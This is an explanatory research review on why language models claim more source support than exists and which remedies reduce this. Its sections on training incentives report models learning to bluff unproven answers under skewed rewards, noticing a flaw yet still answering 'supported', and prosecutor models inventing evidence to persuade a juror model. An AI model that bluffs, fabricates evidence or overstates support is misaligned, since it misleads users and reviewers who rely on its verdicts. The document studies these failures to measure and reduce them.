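The last column and the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are this report's calculations from the published accuracy, rates and index. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8. It gave slightly fewer right answers than GPT-5 and far fewer wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly attributed Anthropic's lead on the index to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to high accuracy.

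But weaker models were not always more careful. Haiku was much less accurate than the other three and usually declined to answer when it lacked the answer, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about as inaccurate but guessed far more. Jackson and colleagues found models with every combination of high or low accuracy and high or low reliability.

The index also has a weakness. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested, even though it would be no more useful than the program that approves every court citation.

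In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing some easy and published questions and adding new ones, so the new scores are not comparable with those from 2025. In the results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of the models listed, 68 per cent, and an index of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 per cent of all the questions wrongly (68 − 22 = 46), or roughly 69 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

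Gemini 4 Carbon had the best index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If x is its accuracy in per cent, then x − 0.11(100 − x) = 54, so x is about 59. It gave wrong answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answered about nine more correctly than Carbon did and about 17 more incorrectly.

Newer models show the same combination. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test, but its hallucination rate was 59 per cent. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 55 per cent.

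A high hallucination rate can mislead in the same way as a large false-support share of errors. Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 60 questions it did not get right, or 50 per cent. If its developers teach it the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it gets 60 right and still gets 30 wrong. The rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent, although the model gives no more wrong answers than before. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong does not have this problem, and on that measure Fable 5.1 still does much worse than Carbon.

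These results are only an analogy for judging evidence, because the models were given no source to check. A model that gets the heating value of coke wrong might read the correct figure from a reference book, or decline to answer if the figure was missing. The test does show that a model can answer more questions correctly than its competitors and still be much less likely to decline when it doesn't have the answer. A model that did the same when checking sources would tend to answer "supported" or "refuted" where the right verdict is "not stated".

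## Why do models claim more support than there is?

Training is part of the cause. Researchers have made small models guess more, or stop reporting that a conclusion does not follow, by changing little more than the rewards. It is much less certain how much training explains the errors of commercial models that check sources. The other proposed causes range from well-tested to conjectural.

### Tests that reward guessing

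Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing pays unless p is zero. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than k/(1+k). This threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

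Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive keeps models inventing answers. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still pays whenever the search finds nothing useful. A summary of the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

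| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini wins on accuracy, but a penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put it behind.

This explains why a developer might choose a model that guesses, but does not show whether developers do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports a test of a simple safeguard on four commercial models. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question when each wrong answer lost a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly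 cause hallucinations".

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, varying almost only the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model almost never declined to answer and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 per cent of the hard ones, and its wrong answers fell below 2 per cent. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

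There is experimental evidence that rewards affect how often a model guesses. But the incentive to guess applies less directly to support verdicts, because "not stated" is itself an answer and earns a full point when it is correct. A model trained for accuracy on such verdicts should pick the most probable one, which favours "supported" only if most of the training claims are supported. Otherwise, the incentive explains false support only if models that learned to guess on other tasks also guess on support verdicts, which is a conjecture.

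Kalai and colleagues also explain errors that arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This accounts for invented birthdays but not for a model misreading a document in its prompt.

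### Is guessing a fixed habit?

If training had made guessing a fixed habit, instructions would do little to change it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still rarely declined. The four commercial models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did decline more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored worse than a program that always declines.

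*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the wording of a prompt affected how often models declined to answer far more than the required confidence did. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, telling them to answer only if they were at least 75 per cent likely to be right. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the share by less than one percentage point.

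These models could easily decline to answer, but they did not weigh their chance of being right against the threshold. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right, they scored only 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor knowledge of their own limits therefore can't be the whole problem.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about everything. The proof does not predict that errors will tend towards "supported", and a model can avoid many errors by declining to answer. The second is training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that training passes this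 preference on to the model. Training on ratings could well lead to overstatement, but neither paper tests whether it affects verdicts about sources.

### When a bluff pays better

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when a reward pays for claims that nobody has proved. Their main task resembles checking a claim against a source. Each problem gives some facts, a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a goal. The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow from the facts. To make the underivable problems, the researchers changed one element of one rule in a derivable problem, so the two kinds look alike. The reward was:

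| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | b |
| "Underivable" with a correct list | r |
| "Underivable" with a faulty list | 0 |

If the goal does not follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b. The honest answer earns r, but only if the list is correct. If the list is correct with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average, so the model should keep giving it when pr is greater than b. The main model, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, started with 77 per cent of its lists correct, so r has to be more than about 1.3 times b.

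The prediction held up well in one direction. Across seven set-ups, including finding bugs in code and declining maths questions, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. On the main task, collapse means giving the honest answer to 20 per cent or less of the underivable problems.

When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model's lists improved in time. At 0.80, the main model collapsed. At 0.95, its share of honest answers fell to 6–48 per cent in four runs, then recovered to 68–85 per cent. The share of correct lists rose to about 86 per cent in these runs, so honesty came to earn more reward than bluffing. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate but without checking the lists, all four runs collapsed.

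Rewarding correct answers can also encourage bluffing. When a goal does follow, the model earns a reward for answering "derivable", which makes it more likely to give that answer to other problems too. The effect was clearest on code, where the model had to label programs "correct" or "buggy". At a ratio of 1.25, the model recognised only 26 per cent of buggy programs after ten training steps. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, it recognised 92 per cent, but by step 30 it no longer labelled any correct program "correct". Each figure comes from a single run.

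By analogy, training on many supported claims could make a model too ready to answer "supported", and rewarding "not stated" too much could make it miss support that is there. Nobody has tested this on support verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproven answers, and when they rewarded only valid proofs and correct lists, the honest share stayed between 90 and 99.5 per cent. Their models were also small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters. However, they cite an earlier experiment by Song and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training, with a reward for declining them, reversed the effect.

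### What remained after honesty collapsed

Before the training began, Bottman and Oblomkov built a simple classifier that used the model's activations to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models. When given one problem of each kind, it still scored the derivable one higher 92 to 99 per cent of the time.

However, the scores for underivable problems had risen, so with its original cut-off the classifier now labelled 55 to 98 per cent of them "derivable". In signal-detection terms, the two groups were still well separated, as with a high d′, but most of both now lay on the "derivable" side of the cut-off.

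The evidence grades of the medical claims could be guessed from their wording, but these paired problems differ in only one element, so the classifier probably did not rely on length or style. The result is good evidence that the activations still contained the distinction. Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing, but they did not test whether the collapsed models used the distinction.

### Checking only when asked

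A model may also be able to spot a flaw but fail to look for it during another task. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst backed an estimate with impossible statistics. One example was an estimate of 75 per cent based on 2,400 customers, with a confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. An interval that narrow would require data on millions of customers.

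Pradhan and Goley first asked the models to review the analyst's claim alone, then had them estimate the figure from the whole conversation. The last three columns show how much of the four sources' combined influence on the estimate came from the analyst, depending on the statistics in the claim:

| Model and subject | Flaw named when reviewed alone | No statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
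|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, customers | 100% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, customers | 100% | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| Qwen 32B, customers | 95% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public health | 96% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, public health | 97% | 76% | 88% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B, public health | 93% | 55% | 65% | 63% |

In the public health case, where the flaw was an implausibly high correlation, all three models gave the analyst more weight when the analyst cited the impossible statistics than when the analyst cited none. In the customer case, Opus and Sonnet gave no extra credit for the impossible interval. The public health results support Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that models treat fabricated statistics as valid, but that conclusion is too broad given the customer results.

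Models sometimes questioned the statistics but relied on them anyway. In one case, Sonnet called an interval "suspicious" in its written reasoning but still gave the analyst "significant weight". The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29 per cent of their responses about customers, and still endorsed the analyst in 48 to 77 per cent of those. Opus questioned the interval and then endorsed the analyst in about 10 per cent of all its responses, and never questioned the interval in 85 per cent.

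Models treated the same claim differently in the two tasks, which is experimental evidence that scrutiny depends on the situation. But the request and the number of sources both changed between the tasks, so either could be responsible. Further tests suggest that the request matters, at least for some models. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matches the other sources, to 1, where it matches the analyst. When they told Opus exactly which statistical checks to make, its reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones. They describe the effect of such prompts as blanket scepticism, but Opus clearly became better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones.

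### Training to persuade

Models can also learn to invent evidence because it wins arguments. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutors were rewarded mainly for how much they raised the probability of conviction stated by another model, which played a juror. Against a sceptical juror, they invented about one claim per trial at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps.

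This part of the evidence is experimental. A separate, correlational analysis of 8,800 trials found that inventing and misrepresenting evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror. Logical arguments were also associated with success.

Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether claims invented at various stages of training were facts about the case. Later versions of the models accepted more of the same claims as true. The models also made more mistakes when the question interrupted the trial than when they saw only the case and its evidence. But this test contained only invented claims, so the models may have become worse at telling fact from invention, or just more likely to answer "true" to any claim.

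Models trained to recognise inventions became almost perfect at it, yet used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as models without this training. Penalising such tactics cut them by more than half without significantly improving recognition. Most of that reduction was in coercive tactics, so we can infer less from it about invented evidence. Still, the results make it less likely that poor recognition was the main cause of the prosecutors' conduct.

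A model that checks citations has no juror to persuade, but training on human ratings could still lead it to overstate support if raters reward answers that sound well supported. This study does not test that possibility.

### Related text and background knowledge

Verdict tests suggest two more immediate causes. Models may mistake a shared topic for support, or they may rely on background knowledge instead of the text. The evidence for the first is stronger. Verma's experiment with altered citations provides evidence that related text leads to more errors, but it does not prove that models treat the topic itself as support, because a related page is also harder to rule out.

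Demir and Canbaz inferred the role of background knowledge from a small set of wrong answers. They made no comparison that varied what the models already knew, so this remains a conjecture. Background knowledge also cannot explain most cases in which a model approves a claim that is both false and unsupported by the text.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether models overstate support because of their background knowledge or because the claim and the source share a topic. Researchers could write claims about a source's exact subject that the source neither supports nor contradicts, making half of them true and half false. Models should accept more of the true claims as supported if background knowledge is responsible, but accept both kinds about equally often if a shared topic is enough. Invented court decisions would be a further check, since a model cannot have learned about them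 in training.

Both explanations are compatible with the effects of training. Rewards may lead a model to approve claims on slight evidence, such as a familiar fact or a related passage.

### Did the model notice?

A model that wrongly answers "supported" may have failed to notice that support was missing, or it may have detected this and answered "supported" anyway. Like Xu's follow-up questions about conflicting evidence, the separate reviews in the study by Pradhan and Goley cannot settle the matter, because a new question may prompt a new check. Three other tests would be more informative:

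| Test | If the model did not notice | If it noticed but did not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Examine its activations as it gives the verdict | Supported and unsupported claims look alike | They differ, even when both get "supported" |
| Make false support more costly | It approves fewer claims of both kinds | It rejects mainly unsupported claims |
| Read its reasoning before the verdict | It raises no objection | It raises an objection, then answers "supported" |

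The first test has given opposite results. Bottman and Oblomkov found the distinction intact in collapsed models. Pradhan and Goley trained classifiers to tell valid from impossible statistics on one subject, then tested them on another. The classifiers' average scores were 0.87 and 0.88 when two open models were given a claim alone, where 0.5 is chance, but fell to 0.52 and 0.56 when the claim was part of a conversation. This suggests that the models did not detect the flaw in conversation.

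But it is doubtful that those classifiers detected whether the models recognised a flaw. In marketing, the third subject, Qwen named the flaw in only 1 per cent of its separate reviews and OLMo never did. Yet classifiers trained on customer claims scored 0.78 and 1.00 on the marketing claims. They may have detected unusually precise numbers, which the flawed claims in both subjects contained.

On the second test, Verma's stricter instructions made most models both stricter and slightly more discerning. Such instructions can also make a model check more carefully, so even a clear improvement would not prove that it had detected the problem the first time.

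In most of Pradhan and Goley's cases, the models' written reasoning contains no objection, which favours the first explanation. There are clear exceptions, such as the small Qwen model that wrote out why the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day and then gave the verdict "supported". Written reasoning can also leave out things that affected the verdict, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that a model noticed nothing.

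It is unclear whether GPT-5 had detected that a statement was missing when it claimed that a page "expressly states" it. Outside researchers cannot examine the model's activations, and Verma's results do not answer the question.

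## What reduces false claims of support, and at what cost?

A model that never answers "supported" has a false-support rate of zero but is useless. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring both how much false support or false attribution it removes and how much missed support, abstention or expense it adds. All the remedies in earlier sections had both effects. Verma's page-checking instructions caught more wrong pages but rejected more valid citations, the sufficiency gate removed many right answers along with wrong ones, and the program with the coverage rule changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

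### Exact quotations

A simple defence against false attribution is to require a word-for-word quotation for every claim and have a program search the source for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models meet this requirement. They had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, then gave the 14 models relevant sections of American clinical guidelines. Each claim in an answer had to include a short exact quotation. A judging model was then given only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers also labelled 70 cases. One agreed with the judge on 91 per cent of them and the other on 89 per cent.

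| Model | Quotations found in the source | Quoted claims fully supported by their quotations | All claims supported once missing details were looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 33.8% | 88.4% |

Of the 14 models, GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims and Kimi K3 had the lowest. Claude Opus 5 copied all 1,065 of its quotations correctly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims.

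This can happen because the search checks the quotation against the source, but not whether it supports the claim. For example, "The drug group had lower pain scores" could be quoted exactly from the migraine report as support for "the drug cures migraine". In the study, Opus wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The sentence it quoted recommends the aspirin and gives the dose, but does not mention the twelfth week.

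Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. Opus had 345 partly supported claims with a detail missing from the quotation, and for 316 of them a model found the detail elsewhere in the guideline sections Opus had read. A low score in the third column therefore mostly means a reader cannot confirm the claim from the quotation alone. However, in 54 of its 645 quoted claims, Opus went beyond the quotation more seriously by making a recommendation sound stronger, applying it to more patients or turning an association into a cause.

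When Zhang and colleagues told the models that a quotation must support every point of the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The quotations became 27 per cent longer, so readers had more to read. The researchers did not test the models without quotations, so it is unclear how many false attributions the requirement prevented.

### A second model as checker

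A second model can try to judge inferences, which a text search cannot do. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), one call to a model solved a tax problem while another looked for contradictions in it, and the system declined to answer if the second call found any. This raised abstention to 70–83 per cent and lowered accuracy on sound problems by at most 5.1 points.

Checking citations cheaply is harder to do without either accepting unsupported claims or rejecting supported ones. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged 624 claims against the web pages cited for them. The claims came from one long report on 25 subjects, from sourdough to black holes, and the researchers had put errors into about 60 per cent of the claims. According to the reference labels, which a person reviewed, the pages supported only 18.4 per cent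 of the claims.

The most expensive checker, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, gpt-oss-120b. Opus had the best F1 score for recognising support, 0.75 against 0.65, but there were so few supported claims that the difference could be due to chance. The checkers differed more clearly in the direction of their errors. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 18 per cent of the supported claims and gpt-oss-120b rejected 47 per cent.

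Leung and colleagues show the false-support rates only in a chart, but the F1 scores and missed-support rates imply approximate counts:

| Checker | Supported claims rejected, of about 115 | Unsupported claims approved, of about 509 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 (14%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54 | 12 (2%) |

Switching from GPT-5.4 mini to gpt-oss-120b would prevent 59 false approvals but add 33 rejections of sound claims. The two models separate good citations from bad about equally well (d′ of about 2.0 and 2.1) and differ mainly in how readily they approve.

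Leung and colleagues conclude that the checkers' main problem is rejecting good citations, because they caught at least 86 per cent of each type of planted error. But many of the unsupported claims contained no planted error, so that figure does not cover them. The conclusion fits gpt-oss-120b better than GPT-5.4 mini, which made more than three times as many false approvals as false rejections.

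### Larger models, votes and roles

Extra computing power can be used to run a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, every system received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and none could search for more.

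In the version with roles, one copy of the model proposes findings backed by quotations, and another looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it was cited to support, and the program derives a verdict from the remaining findings or abstains.

The table separates right and wrong verdicts among those where the system committed itself, meaning any verdict other than "not enough information":

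| System | Right on all 300 claims | Committed and right | Committed and wrong | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 153 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 118 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Small Qwen, majority of five | 196 | 163 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Small Qwen in all roles | 164 | 130 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

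The larger model made 22 fewer wrong commitments but also 35 fewer right ones. Voting added ten right verdicts, but it used five times as much computation and removed almost none of the wrong commitments. The results for roles fell between these two. Pavlíček and colleagues also combined the roles with the single small model, using the small model's verdict only when the roles abstained. This combination got 195 claims right, about the same as voting.

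Strictness explains much of the larger model's result. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model withheld a verdict. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The researchers also developed their instructions on the smaller model, so instructions written for the larger one might narrow the gap.

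The program's check on quotations did not prevent unsupported verdicts. In a second test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The small model still gave definite verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the version with roles did so on 38. For example, the version with roles gave a verdict of "refuted" on the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It cited a genuine quotation, taken from an unrelated story, about a prank website called React 365.

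### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only where it is right and the first is wrong. In the worked example on measurement, models A and B approve 45 and 20 of the 200 unsupported claims. A publisher could accept a claim only if both models approve it. If their errors are independent, B will approve about 10 per cent of A's 45 mistakes, so only four or five unsupported claims will get through. If B's 20 mistakes are all among A's 45, then 20 will get through, as many as with B alone. The pair rejects 80 to 85 of the 800 supported claims in either case, so when the errors overlap, the publisher loses about as many supported claims but accepts about four times as many unsupported ones.

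Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models, which differ in size, made less similar errors. Replacing a Qwen auditor with Gemma did not make the outcome less dependent on Qwen's mistakes.

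Letting a second stage overrule the first model helped most where the two stages made errors on different claims. The largest gain was ten percentage points, when a small Qwen model audited the larger one. This only raised the larger model to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the small model had reached alone. In every arrangement, the second stage also overturned six to eight correct verdicts.

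### Tracing numbers with a program

A program that works in a completely different way is more likely to make different mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* describes one for papers written by AI research agents. Most unsupported numbers in these papers exist in the agent's files but belong to another experiment or measure, so searching for the number hardly helps. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

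The program compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each matching entry, and gives a higher score when more of them overlap. It then repeats the search for up to ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper does not report. It certifies the number only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy's score.

Of 85 numbers that the program certified, annotators could trace 78 to the right result, a precision of 92 per cent. Its recall is low. After adjusting for the way the researchers chose their sample, it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, and 23 per cent of all numbers. The next table covers 129 numbers that played no part in tuning the methods. It makes recall look better than it is, because the sample contains extra certified numbers:

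| Accepted by | Traceable numbers, of 94 | Untraceable numbers, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search for the value | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| The program | 51 | 6 |
| Both Opus and the program | 51 | 1 |

Requiring both Opus and the program to approve a number cuts Opus's false approvals from 11 to one, but it also rejects 40 traceable numbers that Opus alone would approve. Compared with using the program alone, adding Opus removes five of six false approvals and loses no traceable numbers, though it requires extra calls. If their errors were independent, the two would share about two false approvals, so a single shared one suggests that their mistakes have little in common.

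The program's failure to certify a number is weak evidence that the number is untraceable. In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable. An editor who deleted all 31 would remove more traceable numbers than untraceable ones, so uncertified numbers need another check.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

Training can change what a model discloses about its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to end each answer by naming the supplied material the answer depended on, or writing "none" if there was none.

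To find out whether a piece of material mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model did not adopt it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They dropped the cases in between. They then rewrote only the closing statement of the model's own answers to match these results, and trained the model on the edited answers.

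Their *false-attribution rate* is the share of non-influential pieces that the model credits with influencing its answer. This differs from false attribution as defined earlier, which concerns what a source contains. The *omission rate* is the share of influential pieces that the model fails to credit. For users' suggestions, the rates before and after training were:

| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate |
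|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Omissions fell in all four models, but false attributions rose in two. Qwen3-8B's original false-attribution rate was only 1 per cent because it almost always answered "none".

Training models to report the influence of suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and another AI's answers also helped them report the influence of some kinds of material they had not seen in training, but it hardly helped with notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Training Qwen3-8B on suggestions alone made it worse at reporting the influence of tool results.

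Influence also differs from support, a distinction Wallat and colleagues draw for citations. If a model agrees that the migraine drug is a cure only because a user suggested it, an accurate closing statement would attribute the verdict to the user's suggestion, but the verdict would still be a false claim of support. Zhou and colleagues' training makes influence visible but does not reduce it. When given wrong suggestions, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 59 per cent of the time before training and 57 per cent after. Nobody has tested whether readers catch more errors when they see statements disclosing influence.

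Training for other goals can make models less likely to abstain. *Solving versus Verifying* cites AbstentionBench, a test of 20 leading models, in which extra training in reasoning made abstention 24 per cent worse on average.

### Reviewers who read only the explanation

Many systems leave the last check to a person, who may see the model's reasons but not the source. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation:

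| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

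False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the figure in the last column, was highest among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts their statement that written reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers more.

People shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, at a rate 7 points lower than people shown no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that people remained poor at catching errors whichever kind of explanation they saw, since even the best group accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

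A reviewer who reads only "the page expressly states this rule" can't tell whether the rule is on the page, because the sentence sounds equally convincing either way. The reviewer needs the passage itself, and preferably any evidence against the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers given a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers given nothing, and retrieved passages were the safer aid. Opening the source takes longer, so it is worth doing only for claims where an error would matter more than the time spent checking.

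### When to abstain

Whether to check a claim depends on the probability p that the source supports it and on three costs: $c_F$ for each false support, $c_M$ for each missed support and $c_A$ for each abstention, which sends the claim to a person. If the person always gets it right, the average cost of each choice is

$$\text{approve: } (1-p)\,c_F \qquad \text{reject: } p\,c_M \qquad \text{abstain: } c_A$$

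Abstaining is cheapest when

$$\frac{c_A}{c_M} < p < 1-\frac{c_A}{c_F}$$

Suppose a false support costs a publisher 50 euros, a missed support 10 euros and a human check 4 euros. The system should approve a claim if p is at least 0.92, reject it if p is at most 0.40, and abstain in between:

| Probability of support | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
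| 0.95 | €2.50 | €9.50 | €4 | Approve |
| 0.70 | €15 | €7 | €4 | Abstain |
| 0.20 | €40 | €2 | €4 | Reject |

If nobody were available to check, the system should approve when p is at least 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or about 0.83. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies the approval rule to IT support requests. It sets a penalty of five units for sending a request to the wrong team and one unit for handing it to a person, so the system should act alone only when it is at least 80 per cent likely to be right.

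Whether a model's approvals are worth checking can depend on how many of the claims are supported. When 800 of the 1,000 claims in the worked example are supported, model A approves 840 claims, 45 of them wrongly. Those errors would cost 2,250 euros and checking all 840 approvals would cost 3,360, so the publisher should accept the approvals unchecked. When only 200 claims are supported, A approves about 379, 180 of them wrongly. The publisher should then check the approvals, because the errors would cost 9,000 euros and the checks about 1,500.

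Rejections may also need checking if they could remove a warning like the one about patients fainting. With 800 supported claims, model B rejects 260 claims, including 80 that are supported. At 10 euros for each missed support, these errors cost 800 euros, less than the 1,040 euros it would cost to check every rejection. If each missing warning costs 20 euros, the errors cost 1,600 euros, which is more than the checks.

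These calculations need reliable probabilities, which a model's stated confidence may not provide. It is safer to estimate them from a sample of similar claims that people have labelled. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold cannot increase the average loss on the verdicts a system still gives, as long as its less confident verdicts are no better on average than its more confident ones. If confidence is unrelated to errors, as it nearly was for the Qwen model that rated search results, a higher threshold only adds abstentions.

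The person who does the check can also be wrong. Suppose the reviewer reads only a one-sided explanation and accepts claims at the rates in the exam experiment, 74 per cent of sound ones and 58 per cent of unsound ones. For a claim with a 70 per cent chance of support, the expected cost of abstaining becomes

$$4 + 0.3 \times 0.58 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 0.26 \times 10 = 14.52$$

That is almost as much as approving the claim unchecked, which costs 15 euros, and twice as much as rejecting it.
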